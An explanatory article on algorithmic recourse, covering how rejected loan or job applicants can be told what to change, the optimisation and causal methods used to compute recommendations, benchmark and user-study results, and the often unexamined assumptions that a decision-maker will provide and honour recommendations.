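# Algorithmic recourse and the assumption that it is always provided

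## What is algorithmic recourse?

Algorithmic recourse is a person's ability to turn an unfavourable automated decision into a favourable one by taking steps available to them. Banks, employers, insurers and public agencies use computer models to decide, or help decide, whom to accept. Computer scientists began to study recourse under that name in the late 2010s, and their usual example is a loan. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) describes a 28-year-old software engineer who applies for a mortgage and is rejected by the bank based on its model. She wants to know why the bank rejected her and what she can do to get the loan in the future.

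A recommendation answers her second question. It is the action or actions that the decision-maker tells a rejected applicant to take. The decision-maker is the bank, employer or other body that runs the system, and the applicant is the person the system makes a decision about.

### A worked example

The bank's model is a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, here "approve" and "refuse". Its inputs, called features, are recorded facts about the applicant, such as income, debt or years in a job. A formula combines the features into one number, the score, and the bank approves everyone whose score reaches a threshold. Banks commonly obtain the formula by machine learning, in which a computer uses the records of past borrowers to find the formula that best predicts who repaid.

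Suppose that a bank takes half of an applicant's yearly income, subtracts the applicant's debt, both in thousands of dollars, and approves the loan if the result is at least 12:

0.5 × income − debt ≥ 12

An applicant with an income of $40,000 and debts of $14,000 scores 20 − 14 = 6, which is six points too low, so the bank refuses her. Each $1,000 of debt she pays off adds a point, so paying off $6,000 would be enough. Each extra $1,000 of income adds only half a point, so she would need to earn $12,000 more. She could also combine the two by paying off $3,000 and earning $6,000 more. The best option for her depends on how much effort each takes, which researchers express as a number called the cost. Real models use many more features, and often formulas that nobody could work through by hand, but a refused applicant still needs to find changes that would raise her score enough.

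### Three definitions

Karimi and colleagues quote three definitions from the early literature, and the differences between them matter later on.

*Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2019) describes recourse as an "actionable set of changes a person can undertake" to improve their outcome. Recourse in this sense is a list of features and the amount by which each should change, such as reducing debt by $6,000. The list doesn't specify the order in which the person should make the changes.

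Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to "obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model". Whether someone has recourse therefore depends on both the person and the model. The applicant with $14,000 of debt has recourse even if the bank tells her nothing, because a change within her power would take her over the threshold. Ustun and colleagues can speak of changes that guarantee approval only because they assume the model stays fixed while the person makes them. Later authors have kept this condition. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) defines recourse for a fixed, deployed system as recommendations that take minimal effort, that a person can realistically carry out, and that lead to a favourable decision.

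The third definition comes from *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, 2020), which defines recourse as the systematic process of reversing unfavourable decisions by algorithms and bureaucracies "across a range of counterfactual scenarios", meaning across the various ways things might have gone. The paper distinguishes getting one decision reversed from having the standing power to do so. Someone who overturns one refusal by luck does not have recourse in this sense, because recourse must be dependable enough to plan around. This standard is much more demanding than a list of changes. A model that the bank may replace next month could meet Ustun and colleagues' definition but fail this one.

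Karimi and colleagues try to combine the definitions. They say a person achieves recourse by understanding the decision and acting on that understanding, and a bank offers recourse when it answers both of the engineer's questions. Unlike the definition of Ustun and colleagues, theirs therefore requires disclosure by the bank.

All these definitions take the goal as settled. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) criticizes this, noting that work on recourse usually begins after the target, such as admission, credit or a job, has been set. Whether the person should want that target, or had any say in it, is a separate question.

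### Explanations, appeals and corrections

The kind of explanation closest to recourse is the counterfactual explanation, which describes a similar profile that the model would have accepted. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the standard example of a bank telling an applicant that it refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000. They suggested that a person could use such statements to understand a decision, to contest it, or to learn what to change to get a different result later, though only the last use is recourse.

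A counterfactual explanation also gives the applicant a profile that would have qualified, but not the actions that would produce it. Wachter and colleagues define such an explanation as one in which some features take new values while all the others stay constant, but in practice the others seldom stay constant. The applicant in the example would learn that an income of $52,000 would have been enough. But suppose she earns an extra $4,000 (ignoring tax) and puts all of it towards her debts. Her income is then $44,000 and her debt $10,000, so she scores 22 − 10 = 12 and qualifies with a third of the extra income given in the explanation. Karimi and colleagues therefore rewrite the two questions as "what profile would have led to receiving the loan?" and "what actions would have led me to develop this profile?", and point out that answering the second requires knowing how one feature affects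 another.

Other explanations are of no practical use. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give the case of a job applicant who learns that she would have had an interview if she were three years younger. This may be true of the model, but she cannot make herself younger. The notices that US law requires after a refusal of credit do not necessarily help either. They state the main reasons for the refusal, and, as *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) observes, such reasons are less precise than a counterfactual explanation. For example, a notice may list "too much debt" as a reason without giving the applicant the $6,000 figure.

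Recourse is different from an appeal. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano reserve "recourse narrowly conceived" for refusals based on correct data, where the applicant has to change something about their situation. If the data are wrong, the remedy is an appeal to correct the record. For example, if $6,000 of the $14,000 in the bank's file belongs to a loan that the applicant repaid last year, her true score is 12 and the bank should have approved her. Telling her to pay off $6,000 would be absurd. Since a bank often cannot know whether its data are correct, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano suggest that its letter should describe the profile that would succeed and tell applicants where to appeal if they believe they already fit it.

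People may contest a decision on grounds other than a wrong entry. Huang and Grote distinguish recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contesting, which aims to undo a past one. They imagine a job applicant, Kenji, whom the model would have accepted if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. Kenji can gain another year of experience. The model's dependence on race gives him grounds to demand that the employer revoke the decision, but advice about experience would not reveal that dependence. Huang and Grote add that recourse, unlike contesting, presumes a cooperative setting in which the applicant accepts that the decision was sound and that the recommendation faithfully reflects how the model works.

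### Why debt is the standard example

Many papers use paying down debt as an example because it can raise both the applicant's score and her real chance of repaying. A person with smaller debts has more money left each month for a new loan. Researchers call this second kind of change improvement, meaning a change in what the model is meant to predict and not only in the model's output. Improvement also benefits the lender, and *To Give or Not to Give?* (Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2025) uses debt repayment as its example of a change that makes it worthwhile for a lender to give recommendations.

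Many other actions raise a score without changing the chance of repayment. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, mention opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, note more generally that an action can lead to acceptance without improving the real state that the model is meant to predict. An applicant may also misreport, which means claiming features they do not have, for instance by declaring debts of $8,000 when they owe $14,000. The false figure produces a score of 12, just as repaying $6,000 would, and a bank that cannot check the figure cannot tell the two apart.

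Debt repayment is also one of the few cases of recourse supported by a large commercial programme. Olckers and Walsh (2023), in *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse*, describe Path to Apple Card, which invites some, but not all, rejected applicants for Apple's credit card to complete a set of personalised steps. One applicant reported having to settle an old card balance that had gone to collections and to cut card debt from over $4,000 to under $670 within four months. Apple said in January 2024 that more than 200,000 people had been approved after completing the programme.

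The example makes recourse look a little better than it is. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano point to Americans whose student loans are so large, and carry such high interest, that they may never be able to pay them down. Bankruptcy rarely clears these loans either. For these borrowers, debt is almost as hard to change as age, so advice to reduce their debt is of little use.

Recourse is also possible outside lending. Huang and Grote give the example of a job candidate who learns that one more internship would have got her an interview, and who can then look for another internship. An insurer might refuse to cover a house with old wiring but accept it once the owner has had it rewired. A public benefits agency's system might turn down a claimant who has not registered as looking for work, but approve the claim once he registers.

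### Existence, provision and honouring

The applicant will get the loan only if there is an action she can feasibly take, the bank tells her what it is, and the bank approves her once she has done it. These conditions can fail separately.

The first is existence. A pensioner with an income of $20,000 and no debt scores 10, two points short. He could make up the difference only with another $4,000 a year, and if his pension is fixed and he cannot work, nothing he can do will change the result. In *Prediction without Preclusion*, Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023) call such a result a fixed prediction, and warn that models can shut people out of credit or employment this way without anyone intending it.

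The second condition is provision. The bank may know that paying off $6,000 would be enough but not tell the applicant, who might then guess, pay off $5,000, score 11 and be refused again. The assumption of provision is that the decision-maker gives a recommendation to every rejected applicant who asks for one. Chen and colleagues find this assumption in much of the research on recourse, and present their own work as the first to challenge it. Olckers and Walsh observe that computer scientists have asked what form a good recommendation should take without first asking whether the decision-maker would choose to give one.

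The vocabulary obscures the difference between finding an action and telling the person about it. When Ustun and colleagues write that a model "provides recourse", they mean that a suitable action exists. When Kothari and colleagues write of "recourse provision", they mean the task of computing the action and supplying it to a person, as opposed to checking whether one exists. Neither phrase tells us whether a bank that knows the action will pass it on.

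Honouring comes last, often months later. The assumption here is that an applicant who completes the recommendation then gets the favourable decision. If the bank raises its threshold from 12 to 13 while the applicant is paying off her $6,000, it will refuse her again when she returns with a score of 12. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe a student who spends a year retaking classes to reach the grade average required for a computer science course, then finds that demand has pushed the cutoff up. Wachter and colleagues were careful not to promise that recourse would be honoured. They wrote of what a person could change "based on the current decision-making model", and said only that the person would possibly get the desired result. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) reports simulations in which newcomers and other people acting on recommendations competed for the same outcome. Recourse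 stayed reliable over time under only a small set of conditions.

The promise "do this and we will accept you" covers both provision and honouring, but each can hold without the other. In the model that Chen and colleagues study, the classifier never changes, so anyone who truly carries out a recommendation is approved, but the lender withholds many recommendations. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, considers the reverse case, in which a decision-maker with a limited number of places can advise every rejected applicant who is able to reach the current threshold. The threshold then rises because so many of them follow the advice, and some who followed it can still be rejected.

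The two failures also do different harm. An applicant who gets no recommendation is left to guess, but she has not yet spent anything. An applicant who completes a recommendation that the bank then does not honour has already spent money or effort on it, though if she paid down debt, she at least owes less than before. The causes differ too. The decision-maker chooses whether to disclose a recommendation at the time of the refusal, while a later refusal may come from new data, a change in the economy or the actions of other applicants, without anyone deciding to break a promise. A law requiring banks to give every rejected applicant a recommendation would therefore not guarantee that they honour it, and a bank's promise never to alter its model or threshold would protect only the applicants it had chosen to advise.

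## How is a recommendation computed?

Computing a recommendation means searching for the cheapest change to an applicant's features that would make the model accept them, among the changes they are able to make. Ustun and colleagues write the problem like this:

minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

Here x is the list of the applicant's features, which in the loan example are an income of 40 and a debt of 14, both in thousands of dollars. The action a lists the change to each feature, so paying off $6,000 means a change of 0 to income and −6 to debt. Her profile after the action is x + a, with an income of 40 and a debt of 8. The classifier f gives +1 for approval and −1 for refusal. A(x) is the set of actions open to someone with her profile, and a ∈ A(x) means that the action must belong to that set. The term cost(a; x) is the effort the action would take her.

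For the bank in the example, the condition f(x + a) = +1 comes down to simple arithmetic. The applicant is six points short, so she needs

0.5 × extra income + debt repaid ≥ 6

Many combinations satisfy this, and the cost function determines which one the bank recommends. Proposed methods differ in how they measure cost, which actions they allow, and how they model the effect of the applicant's actions on her other features.

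### The nearest accepted profile

The method that Wachter and colleagues published in 2017 doesn't measure effort at all. It looks for the accepted profile that is most similar to the applicant's own, by solving

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f_w(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

In this formula, x′ is the profile the method searches for, y′ is the score it should reach, and f_w is the model's score, where w stands for the numbers the model learned in training. The distance d(x, x′) measures how far x′ is from the real profile x. The multiplier λ sets the penalty for missing the target score, and the program gradually raises it until it finds a profile whose score is close enough to y′.

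For the same applicant, the recommendation depends heavily on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much people typically differ on it, and adding up the results. Suppose this deviation is $15,000 for income and $5,000 for debt. Earning $12,000 more is then a distance of 12/15 = 0.8, and paying off $6,000 is a distance of 6/5 = 1.2, so the nearest accepted profile has an income of $52,000 and the same debt as before. Without the division, paying off debt would be the smaller change, at $6,000 against $12,000. With straight-line distance, also without the division, the nearest accepted profile would be one in which the applicant earns $2,400 more and pays off $4,800.

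Wachter and colleagues found similar effects with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For each student, they computed the nearest profile that would get an average prediction. With straight-line distance, one of these profiles had a grade average of 8.4, about twice the usual American maximum. With their preferred distance measure, the grade averages stayed the same and the exam scores changed, but for the two black students among their five examples, the nearest profile also changed the student's race to white. Wachter and colleagues treat this as evidence that the network's predictions depended on race, but no student can follow a recommendation to change race.

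### Restricted actions and percentile costs

Ustun and colleagues deal with such cases through the set A(x). For a feature that nobody can change, such as age, the only permitted change is zero. Other features have a list of permitted values, because a person can't have half a credit card, for example, and can gain a doctorate but not lose one. The method works for linear classifiers, like the bank's in the loan example, which multiply each feature by a fixed weight and add up the results.

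The search uses integer programming, a standard technique for finding the best combination of separate options. For debt, the options might be to repay nothing, $1,000, $2,000 and so on up to $14,000. The program calculates in advance how difficult each option would be for the applicant. A solver then picks one option for each feature so that the total gain in score covers the shortfall with the least difficulty. In the experiments by Ustun and colleagues, this took less than a tenth of a second per person. Since the solver accounts for every permitted combination, it can also prove that an applicant has no feasible action, which a failed search for similar profiles cannot do.

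Ustun and colleagues measure cost in percentiles, meaning a person's rank in the population that the model is used on. One of their two cost functions is the maximum percentile shift:

cost = max over j of |Q_j(x_j + a_j) − Q_j(x_j)|

Q_j gives the share of people whose value for feature j is no higher than the value in brackets. If 70% of people have debts of $14,000 or less and 45% have debts of $8,000 or less, reducing a debt from $14,000 to $8,000 is a shift of 25 percentiles, which gives a cost of 0.25. Only the largest shift counts, so spreading the effort over several features can lower the cost. The measure is used mainly in audits, because a cost of 0.25 means the person can't succeed without moving at least 25 percentiles on some feature.

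For recommendations, Ustun and colleagues prefer a measure that makes each step harder the higher a person already stands. Moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile of income means overtaking a tenth of the people above. Moving from the 90th to the 95th means overtaking half of them, and counts as more than six times as hard. The program solves the problem repeatedly, each time ruling out the combination of features it has just used, to produce a list of alternatives, which they call a flipset.

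Their audits show how much the effort required of an applicant can depend on the model builders' choices. Using records of 30,000 credit card customers, they adjusted a setting to make a model rely on fewer features. The error rate hardly changed, but the median cost of recourse rose from 0.20 to 0.39. In another test, they trained one model without anyone under 35 and another on all ages. Both models approved 10% of people, but the median cost for young adults was 0.66 under the first and 0.14 under the second.

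The search finds whatever changes raise the applicant's score. In the sample lists published by Ustun and colleagues, the changes that would help win approval include dropping a co-applicant and having one more payment 60 to 89 days overdue. A bank could remove these by editing A(x), but only if someone notices them. Even a sensible-looking change may raise the score without making the applicant more likely to repay.

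### What an applicant can change

Karimi and colleagues sort features into three classes. A bank balance is actionable, because its owner can change it directly. A birthplace is immutable. A credit score is in between, because it can change only as a result of something else, such as regular debt payments. A method that treats the credit score as fixed will miss this route to approval, while one that treats it as actionable may recommend that the applicant raise her score by 40 points without including any steps for doing so.

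Some changes are possible only in one direction or under certain conditions. Age can only go up, and in one of the survey's examples a person on a temporary visa can't apply for credit. The order of events can matter too. For example, a patient can have heart surgery only after medication has brought their blood pressure under control. A program can include these rules as constraints on A(x).

Many methods also require the resulting profile to be plausible, meaning that it should resemble the profiles of real people. A plausible profile may still be impossible for the applicant to reach. The survey gives the example of a doctoral student from the Middle East who is refused a US visa to attend a conference. There may be plenty of students from other countries with otherwise similar records who got one, so the accepted profile is plausible, but the student can't change where he was born.

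Cost also differs from the distance between two profiles, although many methods use the same formula for both. The distance between a bank balance of $1,000 and one of $1,500 is the same in both directions, but, as Karimi and colleagues point out, spending $500 is easier than saving it.

### Actions and their consequences

In the formula at the start of this section, x + a changes the features in the action and leaves all the others alone. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera proposed a different approach in *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020), which treats an action as an intervention in a structural causal model. Such a model is a set of equations stating how each feature depends on others. The problem becomes

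minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(S(a; x)) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

where S(a; x) is the profile the applicant would have once the action had worked its way through the equations.

Suppose that in the loan example each extra $1,000 of yearly income lowers debt by $200, because the applicant uses part of the money to repay what she owes. The equation for debt is then

debt = u − 0.2 × income

where u stands for everything else that affects her debt. The program first works out u from her record. Her debt is 14 and her income is 40, so u is 14 + 8 = 22. It then sets her income to a new value, 40 + t, leaves u as it was and recalculates her debt, which comes to 14 − 0.2t. Her new score is

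0.5 × (40 + t) − (14 − 0.2t) = 6 + 0.7t

This reaches 12 when t is about 8.57, so an extra $8,570 of income is enough, compared with $12,000 in the calculation without the causal link. She would end up with an income of about $48,570 and a debt of about $12,290. If she pays off debt instead, she still needs to repay $6,000, because changing her debt doesn't affect her income in this model.

A bank that ignored the link would ask her to earn 40% more extra income than she needs to. It might also recommend the wrong action. Suppose earning an extra $1,000 takes her one unit of effort and paying off $1,000 of debt takes 1.6 units. Paying off $6,000 would then take 9.6 units. Without the link, the program calculates that earning enough extra income would take 12 units, so it recommends paying off debt. With the link, earning more takes only 8.57 units and is the better choice.

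Ignoring causes can also produce advice that fails. Suppose she can earn more only by taking a job she has to drive to, and she buys a car on credit, so that each extra $1,000 of income adds $200 to her debt. If she follows the advice and earns $12,000 more, her debt rises to $16,400, her score is 26 − 16.4 = 9.6, and the bank refuses her again. She would have needed to earn $20,000 more.

*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* gives a similar example with savings, which a person can increase directly by selling possessions or indirectly by earning a higher salary. Advice to raise both salary and savings ignores that higher savings partly follow from a higher salary. Many methods put limits only on the final profile, so they can't distinguish what a person does from what happens as a result.

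The equations are hard to get right. Karimi and colleagues note that nobody can recover a structural causal model from observational data alone. A bank may see that customers with higher incomes have smaller debts, but both could be due to a third factor, such as family wealth. If so, raising the applicant's income would not reduce her debt, and an extra $8,570 would bring her score only to about 10.3. The cruder advice to earn $12,000 more would have worked. A recommendation based on a mistaken causal model can therefore be worse than one that ignores causes, particularly since the least demanding action leaves no margin for error. Even a causal link that holds on average may not hold for this applicant. Later methods deal with incomplete causal knowledge by looking for actions that succeed with high probability rather than certainty.

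Wachter and colleagues defended their choice to treat features as independent. They wanted people to use the explanations to check their records for errors, and an error in one feature doesn't change the others. They also doubted that companies could build an accurate causal model and explain it to the public. This is a reasonable defence of counterfactual explanations, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to look for a better-paid job. The survey found that most research nevertheless concentrated on finding accepted profiles, since this requires less knowledge.

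### How well do the methods work?

Researchers have proposed several hundred methods, usually testing them on different data and with different measures of success. *Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 of them in a single framework with four datasets and four kinds of model. For each technically possible combination, it ran the method on up to 50 people whom the model had turned down. The table gives some of the results for a neural network that predicts whether borrowers will default. "Success" is the share of these people for whom the method found a profile that the model accepts.

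| Method | Success | Average inputs changed (of 20) | Average distance | Total time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 70% | 7.9 | 0.17 | 38 |
| CoGS, designed to change few features | 98% | 1.3 | 0.42 | 1.5 |
| DiCE, designed to offer varied options | 100% | 7.8 | 1.08 | 349 |
| ROAR, designed to survive changes to the model | 100% | 20 | 1.58 | 61 |
| PROBE, designed to survive uncertainty about the model | 50% | 9 | 0.14 | 764 |

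None of these methods is best on every measure. ROAR succeeded for everyone, but its profiles changed all 20 inputs, which would be a lot to ask of an applicant. CoGS usually changed only one input, but by more than the small changes Wachter and colleagues' method made to about eight inputs.

Results also depended on the type of model. On the same lending data, the method of Wachter and colleagues succeeded for everyone when the model was linear, and took less than a second. On data about criminal defendants, a method called LARR succeeded in every case with a linear model but failed in every case with a neural network. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that testing a method only on simple models is dangerous, and that the choice of method should depend on what the user needs.

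The success rate, reported as "validity", shows only that the current model would accept a profile. Nobody in the test carried out a recommendation or reapplied, so the rate doesn't show whether the advice would work for an applicant. The distances are only proxies for effort. The framework also doesn't yet have built-in support for methods based on structural causal models, so the comparison can't show whether those methods give better advice in practice.

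Ahmed and colleagues also checked whether each method performs as its inventors reported. They label 18 of the 27 methods "reproducible", meaning only that the original code and data were available. The results often did not match the published ones. All the numerical claims they tested held up for only three methods, APAS, CFVAE and ProPlace. For ROAR, 36 of 72 figures came within 15% of the published ones. Wachter and colleagues' method had no original code, so Ahmed and colleagues could confirm only that the basic idea works on a small example. A bank choosing a method would be wise to test it on its own model first.

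### Fitting the recommendation to the person

The same action can be easy for one applicant and impossible for another with an identical record. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* therefore proposes asking people about their circumstances before computing anything. Applicants can mark the features they are unable to change, rank the others by difficulty, or give each a difficulty score. The program removes the first group from the set of possible actions and uses the other answers to set personal weights in the cost function:

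cost for person u = Σ w_{u,i} × cost of changing feature i

The sum runs over the features that person u can change, and w_{u,i} is larger for features that they find harder to change. Someone who can't work longer hours because she cares for a child would rule out a higher income, so her recommendation would concern only debt. The paper assumes that applicants answer truthfully, on the grounds that a false answer would only get them less suitable advice.

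In tests on synthetic and real datasets, personal limits made recommendations considerably less plausible and less likely to succeed. Such limits may leave some people with no feasible action. Difficulty rankings had a smaller effect, but the program still sometimes recommended changing the features a person least wanted to change. Accounting for personal limits also revealed differences between social groups in how much effort recommendations required and how plausible they were. These differences are hidden if a method assumes that everyone has the same options. High success rates may therefore be partly due to methods that allow actions people can't take.

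Asking about everything that matters would be hard, and a recommendation can do harm when it overlooks something. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) reports a user study of this problem. Participants recruited online played career counsellors helping students whose internship applications had been rejected. Each student had between zero and five stars in four skills. The participant could choose up to four courses over three semesters before the student reapplied, and each course added one star. The students were at risk of losing their homes and needed to be accepted as soon as possible, so participants earned a larger bonus for quicker success.

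In the first experiment, with 100 participants, some rejection letters described a set of star ratings that would have been accepted. The others listed the three most important skills in order, much like the main reasons that American lenders give for refusing credit. The model behind the decisions had no information about the course timetable. In half the tasks, the courses the letter suggested took three semesters, although another combination would have been sufficient for acceptance after two.

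Both kinds of letter led to acceptance about equally often, 78.5% of the time with the counterfactual explanation and 77.2% with the list of skills. When the timetable didn't conflict with the letter, the counterfactual explanation was slightly quicker, at 2.00 semesters against 2.08. When it did, successful students took longer with the counterfactual explanation, an average of 2.90 semesters against 2.47. Most participants given the counterfactual explanation followed it, while those with the list more often worked around the timetable. Even so, 74% of participants said they preferred the counterfactual explanation, mostly because it was specific.

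Upadhyay and colleagues then tried to improve on the list. Adding bars to show how much each skill mattered didn't help. In a third experiment with 102 participants, letters that gave two accepted profiles raised the acceptance rate to 88.1%, compared with 72.3% for the list. If one of the profiles suited the timetable, successful students took 2.13 semesters, compared with 2.34 with the list. If neither did, they took 2.95, compared with 2.36.

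These were small, artificial tasks, and the participants weren't planning their own lives. The averages for speed also leave out students who were rejected again, which happened more often with the list in the third experiment. Still, the study gives good reason to doubt that it is best to send an applicant only the easiest action. A letter could give two or three alternatives and the features that matter most, so that she can adapt the advice if no alternative suits her.

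### Where the two assumptions enter

The formulas assume that the recommendation will be honoured, because they use the same f for the model used to reject the applicant and the model that will be used to assess her when she returns, perhaps a year later. If f₀ is today's model and f₁ is the later one, the program ensures that f₀(x + a) = +1, but she needs f₁(x + a) = +1. Wachter and colleagues state explicitly that they find the new profile "by holding w fixed". The causal version also assumes that the equations will still describe the world when she acts.

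The applicant's other features also have to stay as expected. Ustun and colleagues warn that someone who makes the recommended changes may still be refused if she unknowingly changes a feature that the list didn't mention. They suggest telling applicants what must stay the same, or recommending a slightly larger change than necessary. If the bank told the applicant in the loan example to pay off $7,000, she would have one point more than she needed.

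The assumption that recourse is provided is harder to see because the formulas have no symbol for it. A program computes the easiest action, and the applicant usually can't run that program herself. Ustun and colleagues' method requires the model's weights, Wachter and colleagues' method requires information about how the score responds to small changes in each feature, and other methods require testing many made-up profiles on the model. Karimi and colleagues think it unlikely that an organisation would give outsiders this kind of access. The applicant therefore depends on the bank both to compute the recommendation and to send it to her.

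The formulas include only the applicant's cost, not what the bank gains or loses by telling her the answer, so they can't show whether the bank would want to tell her. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that a model's owners may be unwilling to give people these lists, because recipients could pool them to reconstruct the model, much as a crowdsourcing project in Germany tried to work out the Schufa credit score formula.

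## Why do researchers assume that recourse will be provided?

Most researchers think of recourse as a way to help applicants, so they see working out what an applicant should do as the difficult part and telling her as a formality. There is also a well-known moral argument that decision-makers ought to tell people how to reverse unfavourable decisions. Neither is evidence that a bank will tell them, and few researchers asked whether it would until the early 2020s.

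### What the main survey covers

The survey that opens with the software engineer's mortgage shows how the field came to think about recourse. Karimi, Gilles Barthe, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera posted the first version in October 2020 and published a revised one in the journal *ACM Computing Surveys* in December 2022. It covers more than 50 technical papers, the earliest from 2014, and later authors, including Chen and colleagues, refer readers to it for an overview. For each method, the survey lists which kinds of model the method works with, which limits on actions it supports, how much access to the model it needs and whether the code is public.

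Karimi and colleagues divide what these methods produce into contrastive explanations and consequential recommendations. The term "contrastive" comes from research on how people ask questions. Someone who asks why something happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else, such as why the bank refused her instead of approving her. In this field, contrastive explanations are counterfactual explanations. A consequential recommendation is a set of actions worked out with a causal model. Karimi and colleagues compare it to a doctor's advice to a patient with diabetes who knows that lower blood pressure would reduce his risk of heart failure, but not how to lower it.

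A program that computes a recommendation in this way also produces an explanation, because the causal model gives the profile that the actions will lead to. But a program can produce an explanation without computing a recommendation.

The survey found that most methods produced only explanations. Its 2020 version classifies only two of 54 methods, MINT and Probabilistic Recourse, as producing recommendations, and Karimi and his co-authors developed both. The classification is strict. It counts the method of Ustun and colleagues as producing explanations because the method treats features as independent, even though its lists tell people what to change. A looser definition would count more methods as producing recommendations, but very few methods took account of what happens after an applicant acts.

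### The assumptions it lists

Karimi and colleagues name five assumptions they found in existing work. The table shows how each could fail for the applicant with $14,000 of debt.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The workings of the world are known and do not change | Rents rise, so earning more no longer helps her reduce her debt |
| The model is fixed | The bank retrains its model before she reapplies |
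| Only the applicant's own actions change her situation | Her employer cuts her hours while she is paying off debt |
| Everyone acts truthfully | She declares debts of $8,000 without having repaid anything |
| Everyone has the same aim | The bank would do better if she didn't know what to change |

The first three assumptions concern honouring, which the survey discusses at some length. It covers recommendations that work only with a certain probability, models that change over time, and conditions that no applicant controls, such as the state of the economy. It also mentions systems that allocate kindergarten places or housing for low-income families, where one person's result can depend on who else applies.

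The last two assumptions are more relevant to provision. In the survey's words, the parties want to minimise "an agreed-upon objective function", which in the standard formulas is the applicant's cost. A bank that shared this aim would tell her the easiest way to get a loan. A shared aim therefore implies that recourse will be provided, but Karimi and colleagues never state provision as a separate assumption. They don't discuss a bank that computes a recommendation and withholds it.

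Researchers come closest to questioning this assumption when they discuss dishonesty. An applicant who has learned something about the model, perhaps from recommendations given to similar people, may exaggerate her own features. The decision-maker can also breach trust. A refusal often has several true explanations, and an organisation can choose the one that makes it look best. Suppose an applicant could reverse a refusal either by paying off debt or by moving to another neighbourhood. The bank may prefer to tell him about the debt, because the other explanation would reveal that its model penalises people for where they live.

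Karimi and colleagues conclude that this calls for a regulator, perhaps with random audits of either party. They also suggest requiring organisations to give a minimum number of different recommendations, but note that this would conflict with security because more recommendations reveal more about the model. Both proposals address the choice of explanation. An auditor who examined only the letters a bank had sent would miss the applicants who received no advice.

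The survey even describes risks that could lead a bank to say nothing. If a bank tells an applicant the smallest change that would work, it also tells her that every smaller change would fail. Suppose the applicant in the loan example learns that she must pay off at least $6,000 if her income stays the same. She now knows that the bank would refuse anyone with an income of $40,000 and debts of more than $8,000, including a friend who earns the same and owes $10,000. Karimi and colleagues regard this as a violation of the friend's privacy. With enough such answers, someone could also reconstruct the model, as Ustun and colleagues feared. The survey treats these as technical problems that call for better defences, and doesn't discuss the fact that a bank could avoid them much more simply by sending fewer recommendations.

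One reason may be the way Karimi and colleagues separate recourse from related fields. In data mining, research on "actionable knowledge extraction" solves almost the same mathematical problem, looking for changes that would move a case from one class to another. Karimi and colleagues say the two differ mainly in purpose. Recourse is meant to build trust with the person, whereas the data mining work mostly aims to increase profit or meet some other business goal. The distinction is reasonable, but it leaves the study of the decision-maker's interests to the other field. A bank deciding whether to write to a rejected applicant will probably consider profit as well as trust.

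### Changes between the 2020 and 2022 versions

The list of assumptions and the proposal for audits are nearly identical in the two versions. The later version covers 60 methods, the newest from November 2020, so it does not cover methods from the two years before its publication. It no longer labels each method as producing explanations or recommendations, but it keeps the conclusion that most produce explanations.

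The revised version says more about honouring recommendations. It points out that outside events such as inflation can change which actions are open to a person. It also suggests studying recourse as a sequential game, in which the parties act in turn and each considers what the other may do, because recommended actions take time to have an effect. It describes a recommendation as "in a sense" a binding contract to offer something once the applicant meets certain conditions. Karimi and colleagues cite no law that would make it one, so this is better read as a description of what an applicant could fairly expect.

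The additions slightly strengthen the assumption that recourse will be provided. Karimi and colleagues now write that the various definitions of recourse share "the desire to assist" people whom automated systems have treated unfavourably. They also add, in a sentence about coverage, that ideally "the algorithm offers recourse to all individuals". In the survey, coverage is the share of rejected applicants for whom a method finds a feasible recommendation, so a bank's program could achieve perfect coverage even if the bank never sent applicants their recommendations.

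Even if the bank wrote to everyone, the recommendations could be much harder to follow for some groups than for others. Both versions give an example of two groups with the same average score and refusal rate, but one group's scores are more spread out. That group's rejected members are further below the threshold on average, so they have to do more to qualify. Karimi and colleagues conclude that fairness in recourse is separate from fairness in the decisions.

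### The moral argument

Later authors who want to justify giving everyone recourse usually cite Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, who start from the way people plan. To save for a holiday in Hawaii next year, someone may need a second job, which requires a certificate, which requires a course. Taking the course makes sense only if she can trust that it will be enough to get the certificate, and that inflation won't wipe out her savings before she buys the ticket.

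Many of the steps in such plans now depend on decisions by algorithms and bureaucracies. A man may be counting on a loan to buy a car so that he can drive to a better-paid job and support his family. If the bank refuses the loan, he may also lose the chance to take that job. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano support this point with a study of people in New Jersey whose driving licences had been suspended, often for reasons unrelated to safety. Of these people, 42% reported losing their jobs. Of those, 45% said they could not find another, and 88% of those who did reported earning less. These figures don't show how many would have lost their jobs anyway, but they illustrate how far the effects of one administrative decision can spread. Many people also have little money to fall back on. According to a US Federal Reserve survey, 46% of American adults could not meet an emergency expense of $400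 without borrowing or selling something.

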